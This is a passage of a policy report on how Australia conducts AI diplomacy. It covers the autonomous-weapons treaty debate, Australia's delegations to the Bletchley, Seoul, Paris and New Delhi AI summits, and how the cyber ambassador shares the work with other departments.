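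The states that defend existing law do so for different reasons. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to keep control of its weapons. The United States asked for more time to clarify how the law applies, and suggested that governments tell each other how they put it into practice. Australia's 2021 strategy similarly recommended clarifying the law for particular technologies. Singapore hoped for binding rules eventually, but said that a premature treaty would have little effect if the countries with the most advanced weapons stayed out.

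The Red Cross replied that governments should not use their remaining differences as a reason for delay, since they could settle them during negotiations. Norway suggested that the negotiations could produce practical guidelines as well as binding rules. Neither reply fully answers Singapore, because a major military power can still refuse to join whatever the others negotiate. But relying on existing law also requires cooperation, especially in legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would be lawful. The experts could not agree on when a state should repeat the review after modifying a weapon, which matters for systems whose software changes often.

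Australia has helped both sides make their case. In April 2026, it hosted a regional disarmament meeting with New Zealand and the Philippines, which both want to negotiate. The speakers included the Austrian diplomat Kmentt (*Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, 2026).

Support for negotiations was growing by then. In August, the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. By the middle of the CCW's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

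But the conference did not start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). Australia can therefore keep supporting the expert group without committing to a treaty, at least until the group makes that recommendation.

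## AI summits and other forums: who speaks for Australia

Governments have held four major AI summits since 2023. Ministers or the industry department led Australia's part in at least three of them, and the official accounts of the Australian delegations do not name the cyber ambassador. The ambassadors have had a larger role in smaller forums, mostly on cyber security or relations with technology companies.

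### The four summits

| Summit | Australia's representatives | Texts Australia endorsed | Ambassador at the time | Ambassador's known part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Richard Marles, deputy prime minister and defence minister; Ed Husic, industry and science minister | Bletchley Declaration | Dowling | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Unclear | Seoul Declaration; statement of intent on AI safety science; ministerial statement | Dowling | None |
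| Paris, February 2025 | Officials including Helen Wilson, industry department, and Lynette Wood, ambassador to France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Dowling | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Andrew Charlton, assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy | New Delhi Declaration | Probably Hunter | None, but DFAT sent officials |

The ambassadors may still have contributed, because officials usually negotiate a summit's text in the weeks beforehand and governments seldom publish the negotiators' names. But if Dowling or Hunter had led a delegation, the Australian government would probably have said so.

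Australia sent its most senior summit delegation to Bletchley Park. It signed the declaration alongside countries including the United States, Britain and China, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*). The signatories affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. Australia also promised to share expertise with Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate leading companies' models. Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency, CSIRO, was to join the panel overseeing an annual report on AI safety research.

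The ministers' comments overlapped with the ambassador's work. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023), Husic said he was less worried about "robots taking over" than about AI-generated disinformation, and Marles said he wanted the countries around Australia to share in the benefits of AI. Dowling raised both subjects in his podcast interview a few months later, but ministers were the ones who spoke about them at the summit. Wong joined Marles and Husic in announcing a separate declaration on military AI, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023).

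Australia's part in the **Seoul** summit is the hardest to establish because the sources conflict. Leaders met online on 21 May 2024, and ministers met in person the next day. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as reproduced by the industry department, lists Australia among the "world leaders" who gathered for the leaders' session. But *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that Australia took part "only in the outcome document". Australia therefore seems to have endorsed the declaration without joining the leaders' discussion.

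The participants list in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes Australia but gives only the names of governments and organisations, so it is unclear who, if anyone, represented Australia when the ministers met.

Before the summit, The New Daily (2024) reported that governments were expected to agree on how to regulate AI in practice. The summit texts put more emphasis on cooperation and safety research. Several countries also committed to working together through a network of AI safety institutes, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) said it would coordinate Australia's part.

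The best evidence that Australian officials shaped a summit comes from **Paris**. Australia was on the steering committee and working groups that led the work on the outcomes, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department does not say who represented Australia on these bodies, so Dowling or his staff could have taken part. Its group photograph shows five members of the delegation, including Wilson, a deputy secretary of the department. With them is Mathias Cormann, head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The only ambassador in the photograph is Wood, Australia's resident envoy in Paris.

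Other Australian agencies also acted on their own subjects. The online safety regulator, eSafety, led Australia's representation on a statement about gender-based harassment and abuse online. The national privacy regulator signed a joint declaration on AI and data protection with its counterparts from Britain, France, Ireland and South Korea, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authorities from Australia, Korea, Ireland, France and United Kingdom signed*. The main statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), covered only civilian uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". It therefore excluded military AI, one of the subjects on which DFAT's disarmament diplomats have the most experience.

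The **New Delhi** summit was partly a trade mission for Australia. Charlton planned to speak about giving workers a voice as companies adopt AI, meet counterparts from countries including the United States and India, and discuss investment with technology companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Visit to India to promote Australia's National AI Plan*. Charlton wrote of leading the Australian delegation in *20 years of partnership*, an article for the visit. The delegation included officials from DFAT, the industry department and the government's trade and investment agency, according to The Australia Today's *Australian firms secure key deals through AI impact summit in India*. The DFAT officials could have included Hunter or members of her staff, but the article does not name them.

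Ninety countries, including China, Russia and the United States, backed the declaration, as did the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. To gain such broad support, the declaration did without binding commitments. The text published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary. One of them, the Trusted AI Commons, is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice for making AI systems secure and reliable. On security, the declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", a much weaker approach than the mandatory safeguards Australia announced for AI developers nine months later.

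### How departments divide the work

The industry department leads for Australia at the summits mainly because they cover subjects close to its domestic work. It wrote the country's AI ethics principles, promotes investment in AI and deals with the companies that develop and use the technology. When another government asks how Australia plans to test models or support its AI industry, the department's officials are better able to answer than a diplomat.

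DFAT's strength, by contrast, is that its staff know how to negotiate with other governments and how a statement on AI might affect Australia's position on trade, human rights or cyber security. The ambassador's coordinating role could include preparing for a summit even if a minister leads the delegation.

Home Affairs, the domestic security department, is interested in how hostile states or criminals could use AI or the infrastructure behind it. Information Age reported that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, and the head of the intelligence agency ASIO had raised concerns that foreign states might use Australian data centres for interference. Such a concern can become a diplomatic problem if the data centre's owner or the suspected state is overseas.

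Australia's AI Safety Institute is meant to provide technical expertise. According to Charlton's February 2026 release on the New Delhi visit, the government was committed to establishing the institute, which would make it easier to work on safety with like-minded countries. Australia had joined the international network of safety institutes well before then, as one of 10 founding members, and its delegation attended the network's second meeting while in Paris. Until Australia had its own institute, the industry department had to find experts elsewhere in the government and research community.

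Suppose a partner country discovers that a new AI model can break into the control systems of power companies. The institute would be the natural body to test the model with its foreign counterparts, while Home Affairs would work on protecting Australian power companies. The industry department would consider what to require of the developer. The ambassador could then help organise a joint warning, offer assistance to Pacific governments or press other states not to use the model for attacks. This division of work would suit each body's expertise, but unless the four shared information quickly, the partner country might receive four different replies.

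The government has not published a clear rule on who leads when a forum covers all these subjects. The cross-government group announced in 2021 could settle such questions if it still meets.

### Retreats with Denmark

The clearest example of an ambassador helping to run a technology forum is the Cyber and Tech Retreat, which Feakin co-chaired from 2019 with Denmark's tech ambassador. DFAT and the Danish ambassador's office set it up so that officials, companies and academics could speak frankly about technology and foreign policy.

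Unlike most UN meetings, the retreats gave diplomats access to people who made decisions about new products. DFAT quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that governments would have to deal with the industry "in new ways" and that more such meetings would be needed. Microsoft evidently valued the format, though companies have an obvious interest in private access to officials who might influence the rules they face.

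The meetings were closed, so their results are hard to judge. DFAT mentions emerging technologies and their longer-term risks but does not say how much time the participants spent on AI, or whether any company changed a policy afterwards. It is also unclear whether the retreats continued after 2020.

### The Quad and technical standards

The Quad is a partnership between Australia, India, Japan and the United States. Its leaders set up a working group on critical and emerging technology in 2021, and the group's coordinating committee first met that April. Australian Foreign Minister Payne said in her speech launching the 2021 strategy that the committee planned to meet monthly, produce a joint statement on technologies and set up a dialogue between the four countries' standards bodies.

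Payne did not say who represented Australia on the committee. The work fell within Feakin's remit, and when Dowling was appointed, Riley cited the Quad as an example of growing diplomacy on cyber security and critical technology. Both ambassadors were probably involved, but neither Payne nor Riley describes anything they did there. DFAT also supported the partnership through the Quad Tech Network, which it established in 2020 to fund policy research by think tanks and universities in the four countries.

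Payne called cooperation on standards a priority because she did not want individual states to dominate the bodies that write them. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to design, use or assess a product or process. An AI standard might describe how to check a system for errors before a hospital uses it. Companies often follow standards even where no law requires it, so the details can affect products around the world.

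*Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024) explains that subject experts develop standards by consensus and a recognised body approves them. An ambassador therefore cannot negotiate a standard as a diplomat negotiates a UN resolution. In Western market economies, industry groups have traditionally led the work and governments have respected their independence. In countries such as China, Indonesia and Brazil, government bodies have played a larger part, including by setting mandatory standards for industry.

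The ambassador can help by explaining the process to other diplomats and paying for training. DFAT funded this guide through its technology partnership with India, and its authors' institutions thanked the ambassador for "ongoing support". They consulted officials, companies and researchers in both countries during 2022 and 2023, and found that policymakers and technologists only partly understood how the standards bodies worked. The guide was meant to improve that understanding, especially in emerging Indo-Pacific economies that have fewer experts to send to those bodies.

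### Southeast Asia and the Pacific

The ambassador's established regional forums are mostly about cyber security. Australia takes part in the cyber work of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum centred on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. One group of officials studies confidence-building measures, and a more senior meeting considers information technology security as a whole. AI-enabled attacks would fit easily into these discussions.

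In August 2025, Fiji hosted the first Pacific Cyber Week, where governments, companies and civil society groups discussed what Pacific countries needed to improve their cyber security. Australia sponsors women diplomats from Southeast Asia and the Pacific to attend UN cyber talks and learn negotiation skills. This gives small governments more say in the talks, and DFAT could sponsor diplomats to attend AI talks in the same way.

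Other parts of the government have handled some regional work on AI. At the Paris summit, Australia and Malaysia co-chaired official side events on safe and responsible AI in the region. The industry department's account of these events does not mention the ambassador.

Ministers also speak on the ambassador's core subject. In an October 2026 interview, the assistant foreign affairs and trade minister, Matt Thistlethwaite, said that countries must work together against increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks (CNA, *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*, 2026). The interview, linked to Singapore International Cyber Week, appeared nine days before Wong announced Bopping's appointment.

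### Global forums on civilian AI

Australia helped found the Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments and outside experts together to guide the responsible development and use of AI. In 2021, DFAT listed the United States, India, Japan and the European Union among the other founding members. Members base their work on human rights and the OECD's AI principles.

DFAT cited the partnership as an example of the ethical cooperation it wanted to encourage, so it was relevant to Feakin's job. But the 2021 strategy does not say that he represented Australia in the partnership or name the department that did.

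The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. Both are separate from the UN cyber talks in which DFAT has long been active. DFAT's page on multilateral engagement mentions neither, and it is unclear what part, if any, the ambassador has played in either.

That page is the department's main public summary of the forums where it discusses cyber and critical technology. A copy stored on 2 September 2026 covers the UN cyber talks, regional cyber security, cybercrime and internet governance. The copy refers to critical technologies in general but names no AI forum, not even the Global Partnership on AI.

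The page was out of date, so its omission of AI is better evidence of how DFAT described its work in 2025 than of what Hunter was doing in 2026. It still said that Australia "intends to sign" the UN convention against cybercrime at a ceremony in October 2025, almost a year before the copy was stored. The copy also predates Bopping's appointment by about seven weeks, so it cannot show whether DFAT has since added AI.

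### Criticism of the arrangement

Few critics seem to have argued in print that Australia divides its AI diplomacy among too many bodies. Hogeveen and colleagues came closest, noting the 2021 strategy's ambition to shape global standards and warning that fulfilling it "takes planning, coordination and resourcing". They were writing only about standards, but all three also matter at summits. In November 2026, Prins Ralston criticised Australia's shortage of technical skills, but not its choice of lead department.

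The government does not appear to have answered either criticism directly. It generally says that departments work together. According to The Australia Today, officials described the New Delhi delegation as a "coordinated, whole-of-government approach". The delegation did combine diplomatic, industry and trade officials, but the description does not cover how they settle disagreements or who follows up afterwards.

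Involving several bodies makes sense because the privacy regulator knows more about data protection than an ambassador does, and a minister can make promises that an official cannot. The main drawback is a lack of continuity. Different people led the delegations to Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, so foreign officials had to get to know new Australian counterparts. An ambassador who attended every summit could provide continuity, although recent ambassadors' short terms would limit the benefit.

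It is hard to tell whether the work is thinly staffed, because DFAT has not published how many people in the ambassador's branch work on AI, and the summit delegations are a poor guide to how many officials prepared for the summits.
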